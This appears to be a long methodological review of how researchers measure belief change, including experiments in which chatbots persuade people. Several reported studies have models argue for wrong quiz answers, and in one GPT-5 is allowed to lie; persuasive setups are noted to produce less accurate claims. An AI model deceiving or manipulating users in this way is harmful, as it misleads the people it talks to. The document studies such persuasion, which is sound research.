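Her report affects only the last term, $-(p-q)^2$, which is zero when $p=q$ and negative otherwise. So an honest report gives her the highest expected score, and a report that is off by 10 percentage points lowers her expected score by 0.01.

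Simpler scoring rules can reward misreporting. If she scored $p$ when the statement was true and $1-p$ when it was false, her expected score would be $1-q+p(2q-1)$. This rises with $p$ whenever $q$ is above one half, so someone with a credence of 60 per cent would maximise her expected score by reporting 100 per cent.

The derivation assumes that she cares only about her average winnings. A cautious person might prefer to report 50 per cent, because that earns 0.75 whatever happens. To avoid this problem, economists use the binarized scoring rule, in which the score sets her chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should then report honestly, however much she dislikes risk.

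Another problem arises when the statement is "my answer is correct", as in a quiz. *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) points out that paying people for their stated confidence can distort which answer they choose. Under the quadratic rule, someone who honestly reports a probability of $q$ earns $1-q+q^2$ on average, which is lowest when $q$ is one half. On a question with four options, she might give one option a 40 per cent chance and the others 20 per cent each. If she picks the likeliest option and honestly reports 40 per cent, she expects 0.76 from the confidence question. If she picks one of the others and honestly reports 20 per cent, she expects 0.84. With only two options the problem disappears, because honest reports of 70 and 30 per cent earn the same on average.

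### How people respond to real incentives

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule on a task where they knew the honest answer. They told students the chance, such as 8 in 10, that a random draw had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, and then asked them to report that chance. The students could win $8, and all of them read that reporting honestly gave them the best chance of winning.

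When the screen also showed students exactly how each report would affect their chances, 41.5 per cent of reports differed from the number they had just read, compared with 21.7 per cent without those details. The extra false reports tended towards 50 per cent.

The payoffs may explain the pull towards the centre. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of red but reports 89 raises her chance of winning the prize from 2 to 21 per cent if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 99.99 to 98.79 per cent if the urn is red. Overall she gives up one percentage point, worth 8 cents, and some people evidently accept that loss for a better chance of winning if they are wrong. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the pull, although about a third of reports were still false.

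Distortions of this size can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. When participants weren't shown the payoff details, men were more overconfident than women, which helped to explain why more men entered a tournament, but the gap in confidence disappeared when the details were shown. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data on the urn task in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Their result supports the original analysis, but it doesn't show that other students using a different screen would respond the same way.

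Researchers disagree about that claim. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, asked people questions both alone and in pairs. Each pair had to agree on a number by chat, which let the researchers read their reasoning. For a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20, 97 per cent of individuals correctly reported 60 per cent under the binarized rule, compared with 92 per cent of those who saw no payoff details. For a fair coin, 85 per cent were correct under the binarized rule, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw no payoff details. The chats contained few signs of deliberate misreporting, and most errors on harder questions came from confusion. Most people told the truth even under the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration.

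Healy and Kagel suspect that the screen in the earlier experiment contributed to its result, since students clicked on a slider and saw the payoffs change beside it. They don't present their own study as an exact replication. They recommend explaining the incentives only in the instructions and replacing the binarized rule with a price list. Each row offers a choice between $8 if the statement is true and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1 to 100 per cent down the rows. The row where a person switches to the stated chance reveals her credence, much as in Healy's definition.

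Researchers who recruit participants online may not need to pay them for accuracy. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two incentive schemes with simply asking people. According to a summary of their study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, neither scheme improved accuracy on average, and the binarized rule led to larger errors. But their participants had no motive to hide a probability that the researchers had given them. Paying for accuracy might still help when someone has just argued with a chatbot and may not want to admit that it convinced her.

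A pull towards the centre would also distort measures of change. Suppose the trial result about heat pumps moves the homeowner from 20 to 43 per cent, as Bayes' rule requires. If she reports every belief a third of the way closer to 50, the researchers record a move from 30 to about 45. They would wrongly conclude that she had underreacted to good evidence, because she would seem to have treated the result as only about twice as likely if heat pumps cope with frost as if they don't, when it is three times as likely.

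### Equal steps that need unequal evidence

The strength of evidence in that example is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. Since Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, dividing the new odds by the old shows how much evidence a change of belief requires. For a move from 50 to 60 per cent and one from 89 to 99, the ratios are

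$$\frac{0.60/0.40}{0.50/0.50}=1.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.99/0.01}{0.89/0.11}\approx 12.$$

Both people moved 10 points, but the second needed evidence about eight times as strong. An average change of 10 points could therefore reflect very different amounts of influence, depending on where people started.

The quadratic rule has the same problem. Its expected penalty is 0.01 both for reporting 50% instead of 60% and for reporting 89% instead of 99%, so it does little to discourage understatement near the ends of the scale, where understatement hides the most evidence. A logarithmic rule scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, and it penalizes the second misreport four times as much as the first. But it gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, and no experimenter can enforce an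 infinite penalty.

Researchers could convert all reports to the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of evidence. But small slider movements near either end become large ones after conversion. Moving from 98 to 99 per cent roughly doubles the odds, and moving from 99 to 100 makes them infinite, though people who click on 100 rarely mean that no evidence could change their minds. It seems best to report results on both scales and to distrust any finding that appears on only one.

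### Conviction and confidence beside the answer

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 American adults judge 24 statements each. Half were factual claims, and participants used a slider from 0 to 100 per cent to rate how likely each was to be true. The other half were opinions from an online debate forum, and participants used the same slider to rate how far they agreed. The slider skipped 50, so everyone had to take a side. Participants then read a single AI response and moved the slider again, with their first position still marked. The AI's responses were always correct on the factual claims, and on the opinions they supported the participant half the time.

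Wu and colleagues subtract 50 from each answer. The sign of the result is the person's stance, and its distance from zero is what they call belief strength. They use these two measures to sort every change into five types. The table shows the share of each type twice, because participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10 per cent of cases.

| Type of change | What the person did | Share, by the AI's actual side | Share, by the side the person thought it took |
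|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement | Already agreed and became more convinced | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Weakening | Still disagreed but less strongly | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Unchanged | Left the slider where it was | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moved away from the AI's side | 19.3% | 12.2% |

A yes-or-no question would have missed reinforcement and weakening, which together make up more than a third of the answers. Reinforcement matters because El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes it. Much of the reinforcement here was probably harmless, since people ought to become more confident when a fairly reliable source gives them a correct answer to a factual question.

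Misreading explains many of the deviations. People who had misread the AI's side moved away from it 75 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for everyone else. Some of the remaining deviations may be slips, because a one-point move was enough to count. If so, slips in the other direction would also have inflated reinforcement and weakening.

Stance and strength did not always change together. Emphatic AI answers ("undoubtedly") moved people further towards the AI's side than hesitant ones did, but did not make them switch sides significantly more often. Answers in a neutral tone moved people further than hesitant ones and also made them switch sides significantly more often.

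People moved 15.4 points towards the AI on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions, which Wu and colleagues take to mean that AI has more influence where an answer is verifiable. The difference is hard to interpret because the first figure is in points of probability and the second is in points of agreement. The AI was also always right in the factual task, whereas it argued for either side in the opinion task.

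They also found that people who began with strong beliefs moved less. Bayes' rule predicts this even if everyone gives the evidence the same weight. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves someone from 50 to 75 per cent, but it moves someone at 90 per cent only to 96 and someone at 10 per cent only to 25. To show that strong believers resist evidence, a study would have to compare changes in odds, and only for the factual claims.

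For a factual claim, the credence's distance from 50 adds no information to the credence itself, since a person who gives a claim 90 per cent is by definition fairly sure of it. For an opinion, how far someone agrees can differ from how sure she is of her view, so researchers need to ask about confidence separately. In the main experiment of *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 people answered five yes-or-no questions in Hebrew on Israeli policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. They then either discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram or read a paragraph on each. For half of them, the discussion partner or the paragraphs' writer was a person, and for the rest it was a GPT-4 chatbot.

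People changed between 18 and 24 per cent of their answers, with no clear difference between the four groups. Havin and Kleinman call these changes significant because the confidence intervals exclude zero. That is a weak test, because a share of changed answers can't be negative and would exceed zero even if people merely wavered. The study had no group that answered twice without a discussion or a text. The bot's views provide better evidence, because the researchers set them at random for each participant. At least in the live chats, people often changed their answer when the bot had disagreed with them and mostly kept it when the bot had agreed, a pattern that wavering alone would not produce.

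Confidence rose slightly overall, and by about the same amount whether people changed their answer or kept it. So greater confidence in this experiment doesn't indicate persuasion. A participant who goes from "yes" with a confidence of 6 to "no" with a confidence of 7 has reversed her position, while another who stays at "yes" and goes from 6 to 7 may have become more entrenched against the chatbot. Averaging confidence scores counts both as the same one-point gain. The experiment also had no control group, so people may just feel surer the second time they answer a question.

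### Quiz answers that researchers can check

When a question has a right answer, researchers can tell whether people moved towards the truth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Each question had two options and concerned trivia, an illusion or a future event. Some people took the quiz alone. The others chatted during each question with either a human persuader, who earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

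People on their own answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly. Accuracy was 82.4 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0 per cent and lowering it to 62.4 per cent. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers.

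These people had money at stake, so they probably didn't give wrong answers out of politeness to a chatbot. But a choice between two options detects a change in belief only if it crosses 50 per cent. Someone whom Claude pushed from 95 to 55 per cent confidence in the right answer gets the same full marks as someone who never wavered.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues also asked for confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100, which could fill this gap. But the scale is ambiguous when there are two options. If the number is a probability, 30 means that the other option is more likely, so nobody should answer below 50. But many people probably treat zero as a pure guess. A question such as "What is the chance that A is the right answer?" would avoid the confusion.

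The confidence ratings did help the researchers study how people learn to distrust a persuader. They looked for cases where someone stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After such an experience, people went along with Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. There was no such drop with human persuaders. The analysis is exploratory, and people were not randomly assigned to see through Claude, so those who did may have been more sceptical already. If the experience did cause the drop, one message changed how people responded to the next, and their credence in any single answer would not have predicted that change.

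None of these experiments tracks how a person's credence changes during a conversation. Wu and colleagues asked participants for probabilities before and after they read a single response, but participants could not reply to it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues used live conversations and questions with checkable answers, but measured persuasion by comparing participants with people who took the quiz alone, not with their own earlier beliefs. A study could combine the two designs at little expense. Forecasting questions would suit it especially well, because nobody can look up the answers during the experiment and the researchers can still pay for accuracy once the events have happened.

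### Why attitudes and preferences need other measures

A credence has a unit that means the same thing for everyone, and researchers can compare it both with the truth and with what the evidence supports. This makes it much better than a rating of agreement for judging whether a person ended up believing a claim too strongly. But it covers only part of what a chatbot can change. Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that subsidies will noticeably cut emissions and is certain that they will raise her taxes. Whether she supports them depends on how much she cares about emissions and taxes. A chatbot that dwells on the world her grandchildren will inherit could raise her rating of support from 40 to 70 without changing either probability.

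Researchers can still reward honest answers to questions of this kind. Healy describes a method called the Bayesian truth serum, in which people give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. They earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, honesty is each person's best strategy in a large group if the others are honest too. This would make a "yes" or "no" on subsidies more trustworthy, but it still wouldn't produce a probability.

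The price list also doesn't measure preferences, but for a different reason. It isolates the homeowner's belief because both columns offer the same $8, so whatever the money is worth to her cancels out. This also means her answers can't show whether she prefers a heat pump to a boiler. Two neighbours may both think there is a 43 per cent chance that heat pumps cope with frost, and one may buy a heat pump and the other a boiler without either making a mistake.

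## Whether one number can stand for a person's state of belief

Two neighbours with the same credence may also react differently to the next thing they hear. If noise cannot explain the difference, a credence is not enough to describe a person's state of belief, because the neighbours' histories affect their reactions in ways the credence does not capture.

### The same answer with different evidence behind it

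Suppose a researcher asks two neighbours how likely a randomly chosen heat pump is to keep its house warm through a hard frost. Both answer 50 per cent. The first has never thought about it and considers every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The second is a heating engineer who has seen about a hundred installations, half of which coped. A chatbot then describes five houses picked at random, and in all five the heat pump coped.

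Beta distributions are a standard way to represent such beliefs. A person with a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution gives the next case a chance of $a/(a+b)$ of turning out well. Each good case she learns of adds 1 to $a$, and each bad one adds 1 to $b$. The first neighbour starts at Beta(1, 1) and the engineer at Beta(50, 50), so after five good cases they stand at

$$\frac{1+5}{2+5} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 86\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{50+5}{100+5} = \frac{55}{105} \approx 52\%.$$

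The first neighbour and the engineer both followed Bayes' rule exactly, but a researcher who had only their ratings might conclude that the neighbour was easily led and the engineer stubborn.

One number is sometimes enough. Anyone who starts at 20 per cent and accepts that the trial result triples the odds should finish at 43 per cent, whatever the starting figure was based on. The two neighbours differ because their question is about a success rate, and someone who has seen no cases learns more about that rate from five good ones than someone who has already seen a hundred does.

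Here two numbers are enough: the credence and the amount of evidence behind it, $a+b$. A confidence rating from 1 to 10 roughly indicates the second number but has no fixed unit. It would be better to ask for a range that the person is 90 per cent sure contains the true success rate. The first neighbour should answer 5 to 95 per cent, and the engineer about 42 to 58 per cent.

Even this pair of numbers leaves out trust. If two people have identical beliefs about heat pumps but one has just caught the chatbot in a lie, their beliefs will diverge after its next message. Similarly, some quiz takers followed Claude less often after realizing it was misleading them.

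### Why order effects do not settle the matter

One number may be enough to represent a person's belief even when the order of the evidence matters. As *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* explains, an ideal Bayesian reaches the same final belief in any order, and so does someone who only gives new evidence too much or too little weight. But people who neglect what they already knew should be swayed most by the evidence they saw last.

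The homeowner again starts at 20 per cent, with Grether's $\alpha$ at one half and $\beta$ at 1. She hears one argument that should triple her odds and another that should cut them to a third. She ends at 29 per cent if the favourable argument comes first and at 55 per cent if it comes last. A Bayesian would end at 20 per cent in either order.

Yet her credence is still sufficient, because Grether's rule uses only her current odds and the new message. Two people who follow the rule and have a credence of 40 per cent will respond identically to the same message, however they reached that credence. To refute sufficiency, researchers would have to find people with the same current rating but different histories who respond differently to the same message. They could randomly assign people to one of two conversations, ask for a rating, show everyone the same message and ask for another rating.

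Noise makes the result of such a test harder to interpret. Someone who first answered 20 and now answers 50 probably has a true view slightly below 50, and someone who came down from 80 probably has one slightly above it. Their next ratings will tend to differ even if, apart from noise, those ratings depend only on the true view. Such a difference would show that the current rating is not sufficient to predict the next one, but it would not show that belief has more than one dimension.

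The test also needs many people. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, study a related problem called carryover, where a first treatment changes how people respond to a second. They prove that, under mild conditions, the usual test for carryover is less likely to detect an effect than an ordinary comparison of two groups. To illustrate, they used real answers from 453 people about government spending, where asking about "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" lowered support by 0.28 points on a three-point scale. They added an artificial carryover of 0.20 points for half of the people, and the test did not detect it. So a study that finds no effects of history may have been too small to detect them.

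### A rating after every message

Most chatbot studies cannot examine any of this because they take only two ratings. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) describe PersuasionTrace, a web platform that also takes a rating after every chatbot message. Each of 255 people in the United States had one conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5. They first rated how much they agreed with a statement, from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argued for the other side. It usually sent four messages of up to 300 characters, and its instructions allowed it to lie. Moore and colleagues call the ratings beliefs, though a question about agreement measures something closer to an attitude.

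| Condition | People | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | A debate topic, in text |
| Personal | 106 | A decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job |
| Audio | 24 | A debate topic, with the option of speaking |
| Related beliefs | 84 | Whether social media are making people stupid; they also rated connected beliefs |
| Control | 9 | Something unrelated to the statement they rated, such as dogs and cats |

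In the standard, personal and audio conditions, ratings moved significantly further towards the chatbot's side than in the control group. The control group had only nine participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers also collected data for some conditions at different times, so the groups may have differed from the start.

They looked for patterns over time only in the 84 conversations about social media. An algorithm sorted these people into two clusters by how their ratings changed. The 44 people in one cluster barely moved, finishing an average of about 4 points closer to the chatbot's side. The other 40 moved a long way early on, drifted part of the way back and then settled, finishing an average of about 44 points closer. The average for all 84 works out at about 23 points, which is typical of neither cluster.

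The two clusters do not show that there are two kinds of listener, because the researchers set the number of clusters at two, and the algorithm would have split even a smooth range of people into two groups. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the division mostly reflects how far people moved overall. Fifty-four of the 84 people began at 65 or higher, and people with higher first ratings were more likely to be in the cluster that moved a lot. Their ratings had more room to fall, and regression to the mean would have lowered them anyway.

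People in that cluster also received more emotional appeals. Such appeals may work, or GPT-5 may have used them more when someone was already being persuaded. Among the 32 people in the standard condition, emotional appeals were not detectably linked to persuasion.

### What the first and last ratings miss

Suppose the homeowner goes from 20 to 60 over four messages. She might pass through 30, 40 and 50, or she might jump to 75 after the first message and then slip back through 70 and 65. Her change score is 40 in both cases, but in the second she moved towards the chatbot's view only after the first message. If that message described a trial that never took place, the timing matters a great deal for whether the chatbot manipulated her. The timing is only a clue, though, because she was also thinking for herself between messages and the chatbot adapted its messages to her replies.

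An early jump followed by a partial return looks like evidence of a complicated inner state, but a single number can produce it. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of a claim and follows Grether's rule with $\alpha$ at one half. The chatbot opens with a strong argument that should divide her odds by 6, then sends three weak ones that should each divide them by 1.2. Her credence goes

$$90 \to 33 \to 37 \to 39 \to 40.$$

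Her number rises after the first message because she partly forgets the strong argument each time she takes in a weak one. A Bayesian's number would fall from 90 to 60, 56, 51 and 46, without ever rising. So the pattern in PersuasionTrace could come from one number updated by a biased rule. It could also come from people thinking of counterarguments, which one number would not capture.

Periods when a person's reported number stays the same are also ambiguous. *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024) discusses experiments in which people watch a series of random draws and, after each one, estimate the hidden, changing probability behind them. People often keep the same estimate for many draws and then change it in one step, and they are often quite accurate. Two people who both report 60 may therefore differ in how close they are to changing their answer.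 As the paper's subtitle states, this pattern depends on what people know about the task beforehand and on how they give their answers, so some of it may come from the response format rather than the belief.

### Whether asking repeatedly changes the belief

Asking someone for an opinion gives them no information about the matter itself, so a rational person's final belief should not depend on how often they are asked. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) make this point in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* and tested it with a story about a murder suspect called Smith, whom most people initially judged innocent.

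Yearsley and Pothos recruited 450 and 581 people for the two experiments in *Zeno's paradox in decision making* (2016), the full account of the work. Everyone who began with "innocent" read the same 12 weak pieces of evidence against Smith. Some gave a new verdict only at the end, and others gave one after every six, four, three, two or one pieces. Yearsley and Pothos measured the share of people who answered "innocent" every time. This share generally rose with the number of questions, although it should have fallen, because more questions give people more chances to switch. In the second experiment, it first fell when one question was added.

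They had predicted this from a model that borrows its rules of probability from quantum theory, without assuming that anything quantum happens in the brain. In the model, giving an answer resets a person's state to match that answer. In its simplest form, the probability of answering "innocent" at all of $N$ evenly spaced judgments is

$$\cos^{2N}\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{N}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the total strength of the evidence. If half the people would still say "innocent" when asked once at the end, 73 per cent would do so throughout if asked twice, 86 per cent if asked four times and 95 per cent if asked 12 times. The version that Yearsley and Pothos fitted to their data predicts a weaker effect, because it allows for mistaken answers and for evidence losing force as it accumulates.

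A more ordinary explanation may be that participants were sticking to a position they had defended, since they had to justify every verdict and then saw a reminder of their answer. Yearsley and Pothos consider adding memory of earlier answers to a Bayesian model but reject the idea as ad hoc.

Later evidence suggests that memory matters more than that. Perini, Gronchi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum Zeno effect in decision-making*, asked 3,241 people for repeated judgments about a hypothetical person, either back to back or 30 minutes apart. The 30-minute delays made answers less consistent only when people could not see their earlier ones.

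Participants in PersuasionTrace did not have to justify each rating, but they wrote replies to the chatbot between ratings. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions may encourage people to keep their answers stable. Some of the 44 people whose ratings hardly changed might have changed them more if they had not been asked repeatedly.

In ordinary surveys the distortion seems to be small. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* re-examines the reassuring result of Clifford and colleagues with six classic experiments and 13,163 Americans. Measuring the outcome more than once consistently shrank the estimated effects, but so slightly that the gain in precision usually outweighed the bias. However, these designs typically add only one measurement, while asking for a rating after each of four messages adds four.

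Asking people questions can even change what they do. In the meta-analysis *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, giving people a questionnaire shifted their later behaviour by about 0.06 standard deviations. *Why does asking questions change health behaviours?* examines the idea that a question makes an attitude come to mind more easily. That would fit Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, and it would mean that asking for a rating alters what the rating samples.

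Researchers could measure the distortion directly by letting a random half of participants skip the ratings between messages and comparing the two groups' final answers. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, similarly varies when it measures belief, with some participants rating their belief before they elaborate on the evidence for it and others afterwards. Researchers could also interrupt each person for a rating only once, after a randomly chosen message. This would show how a group's average belief changes during the conversation with little repeated questioning, but a four-message conversation would need about four times as many people, and researchers couldn't track how any one person's belief changes.

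### Beliefs that rest on other beliefs

Two people may both rate their agreement that social media are making people stupid at 60 out of 100, one because she thinks short videos ruin attention spans and the other because she thinks feeds spread nonsense. Evidence that attention spans are fine should lower the first person's rating but not the second's. A description of their beliefs that included their reasons as well as their ratings could predict this difference.

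Moore and colleagues represent a person's state of belief as a Bayesian network. Each belief has a probability, and arrows run from supporting beliefs to the beliefs they support. Each arrow has a strength, so when a message changes one belief, a computer can calculate how much the others change. In the related-beliefs condition, people rated both the main statement and its supporting beliefs before and after the conversation.

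These data allow a rough check on sufficiency. The researchers grouped people who had rated the same beliefs low, middling or high, then predicted each person's outcome from the outcomes of others in the group. The average error was 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this error comes from noise in the ratings, the coarse grouping and differences between conversations. But people who began with similar beliefs across the whole network still had noticeably different outcomes.

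The researchers also built a simulated listener with an explicit network of this kind. It predicted real people's outcomes with an error of 0.143, almost the same as the 0.145 for simulated listeners that were just language models with instructions. The network helped more when a message merely repeated that the statement was true or false. Such messages moved the plain language models more than GPT-5's actual arguments did, but moved the network listener less than those arguments did. The network listener also scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for a plain language model. A language model gave these scores, so they reflect its judgment of human-likeness.

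### Whether a change in one belief spreads

A network of opinions is useful for describing a person's state of belief only if changing one of that person's opinions also changes related ones. Political scientists call this dynamic constraint. They distinguish it from static constraint, where people who hold one opinion also tend to hold another.

Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested it with newspaper opinion pieces. They recruited three samples of between 2,181 and 3,001 people, one of them a sample of congressional staff, journalists and other professionals. Each person read either no article or one of four that criticised government, on rail funding, income tax, veterans' health care or bank regulation. Everyone then answered questions on all four subjects.

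The articles changed opinions on their own subject by 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the sample. Of 144 estimated effects on other subjects, nine were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. According to the paper's *Errata*, the average effect on other subjects was −1.7 per cent of the effect on the article's own subject, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −8 to 6 per cent. Follow-up interviews ten days and a month later found no delayed spread to other subjects.

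Rail funding and veterans' health care are not closely related, so this may be too hard a test. Coppock and Green also tested more closely related pairs of issues. They showed people graphs of income inequality in which a stretched vertical axis made the rise look steep. Belief that inequality had grown rose by about 25 percentage points, but people's views on whether the economic system is fair barely changed. In another experiment, mentioning employers' religious convictions made people more willing to let employers refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. It did not affect answers about religious objections to issuing marriage licences, even though opinions on the two issues were correlated across people.

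That correlation makes the result surprising, but it could arise because people acquire a whole set of opinions from their party or friends without deriving one from another. The Niskanen Center's *How we connect our political beliefs* says, in introducing the psychologist Mark Brandt, that beliefs that go together in a society don't necessarily fit together the same way in one person's mind. The links between beliefs in PersuasionTrace's simulated listener may also differ from those in a real person's mind, because language models chose the supporting beliefs and supplied the strengths of the links. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) found in experiments on language-model agents that a change in one belief did carry over to a related one, so belief changes may spread more in simulated people than in real ones.

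Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt are more hopeful in *Belief system networks can be used to predict*. They argue from two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each that a network estimated from survey answers can predict where a change is likely to spread. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* (2025) nevertheless cites their work, along with Coppock and Green's, as evidence that the spread is weak. Both claims can be true, since a network might correctly predict which attitudes will move even if they move only a little. But Brandt and Vallabha (2023), in *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, found in three experiments that attitudes central to the network were no harder to change than others.

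One proposed reason why changing one belief has little effect on related beliefs is that people find it too much effort to work out everything a new fact implies, as bounded rationality would predict. The homeowner may accept that heat pumps cope with frost and still expect her neighbour's heat pump to fail in January. Researchers therefore cannot infer her other beliefs from the one they measured, and have to ask about each belief that matters.

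### What an adequate state would contain, and its cost

For a conversation about heat pumps, a minimal state would include the homeowner's credence in the main claim, a range showing how much evidence that credence is based on, and her trust in the chatbot. It would also include a credence and a range for each of the few other beliefs that could affect how she responds to the next message, such as whether cold-weather trials are reliable. The state would leave out her past ratings. If adding them improved the forecast of her next answer by more than noise could explain, the state would be incomplete.

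With three supporting beliefs, this comes to 13 answers: a credence and the two ends of a range for each of four claims, plus one rating of trust. Asking for all of them before a four-message conversation, after each message and once more at the end would take 78 answers. At five seconds each, the questions would take six and a half minutes, while a whole text session in PersuasionTrace took about nine. The answers still would not show how the beliefs depend on one another. A full account of four true-or-false claims needs a probability for each of the 16 combinations, which takes 15 separate numbers because the probabilities must add up to 1.

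It would be cheaper to ask all 13 questions only at the start and end, and to ask a random half of participants for just their main credence after each message. To test whether the state is sufficient, researchers could show everyone the same final message and check whether people's earlier conversations still affect their responses. If responses vary as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure study, detecting a 5-point effect of history with 80 per cent probability would take about 230 people in each of two groups. At the $2.50 that PersuasionTrace paid per text session, paying them would cost about $1,150. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people and cost about $4,600.

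## How long the change lasts and whether it builds up

Almost all the ratings described so far came within minutes of a conversation. To find out whether a change lasts, researchers have to question the same people again days or months later. They usually summarise the result as retention, the share of the immediate persuasion effect that is still present at the follow-up. If $T$ is the average rating of people who had the persuasive conversation and $C$ is the control group's average, and both groups started level, then

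$$\text{retention} = \frac{T_{\text{later}} - C_{\text{later}}}{T_{\text{now}} - C_{\text{now}}}.$$

In the earlier example about heat pump subsidies, the chatbot group went from 50 to 61 and the control group from 50 to 52, an effect of 9 points. Suppose gas prices then rise, and a month later the chatbot group averages 57 and the control group 53. The effect is now 4 points, so retention is 4/9, or 44 per cent. A researcher who hadn't re-contacted the control group could only compare the chatbot group's gain after a month, 7 points, with its initial gain of 11. She would report 64 per cent retention, wrongly attributing to the chatbot some of the change caused by gas prices.

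Some people never answer the follow-up, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose the conversation moved the half who come back by 12 points and everyone else by 6, an average of 9. If the effect among those who come back is 4 points a month later, dividing 4 by 9 suggests that 44 per cent of the change lasted, although these people kept only a third of theirs. Both effects therefore have to be calculated from the same people. The result can still be misleading if the chatbot itself makes people drop out. People it annoyed may ignore the next invitation, and nobody in the control group has that reason to leave, so the people who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable.

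### One month after a political conversation

One of the best estimates of how long the change lasts comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also supplied the chatbot instructions for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure study. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each person answered three questions about one issue on scales from 0 to 100, then answered them again at the end. In between, people in the treatment groups talked for two to ten turns with a model that argued for a fixed position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

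Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41 per cent) further than its messages did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52 per cent) further. This works out to about 7 points for a message and 10 for a conversation.

Much of the persuasion seems to have come from facts, or claims that looked like facts. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values moved people less than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added 1.6 points, less than the 3.5 points that separated two versions of GPT-4o with different later training.

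The more persuasive setups also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

A month after the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same issues again. In the conversations that covered ten issues, 36 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, and in another set with a wider range of issues, 42 per cent remained. They calculated both the immediate and the later effect from people who had answered both surveys, which avoids the error in the example above. An effect of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4, so most of it had gone, although they call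 the change durable.

Group averages don't show how retention varies between people. An average of 40 per cent could mean that everyone kept 40 per cent of the change, or that 40 per cent of people kept all of it and the rest kept none.

### What a single follow-up leaves open

If an effect loses the same fraction of its size every day, it decays exponentially. The share left after $t$ days is $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is the half-life. Retention of 40 per cent at 30 days then gives

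$$h = \frac{30 \times \ln 2}{\ln(1/0.4)} \approx 23 \text{ days}.$$

With steady exponential decay, the share left after 120 days, or four such months, is $0.4^4$, which is under 3 per cent. But the same 40 per cent could be permanent, if the other 60 per cent came from a passing mood or from arguments that people soon forgot, and was gone within a couple of weeks. The table compares these two cases, assuming that the temporary part in the second has a half-life of three days.

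| Days after the conversation | Exponential decay | Permanent remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 81% | 52% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% |
| 60 | 16% | 40% |
| 120 | 3% | 40% |

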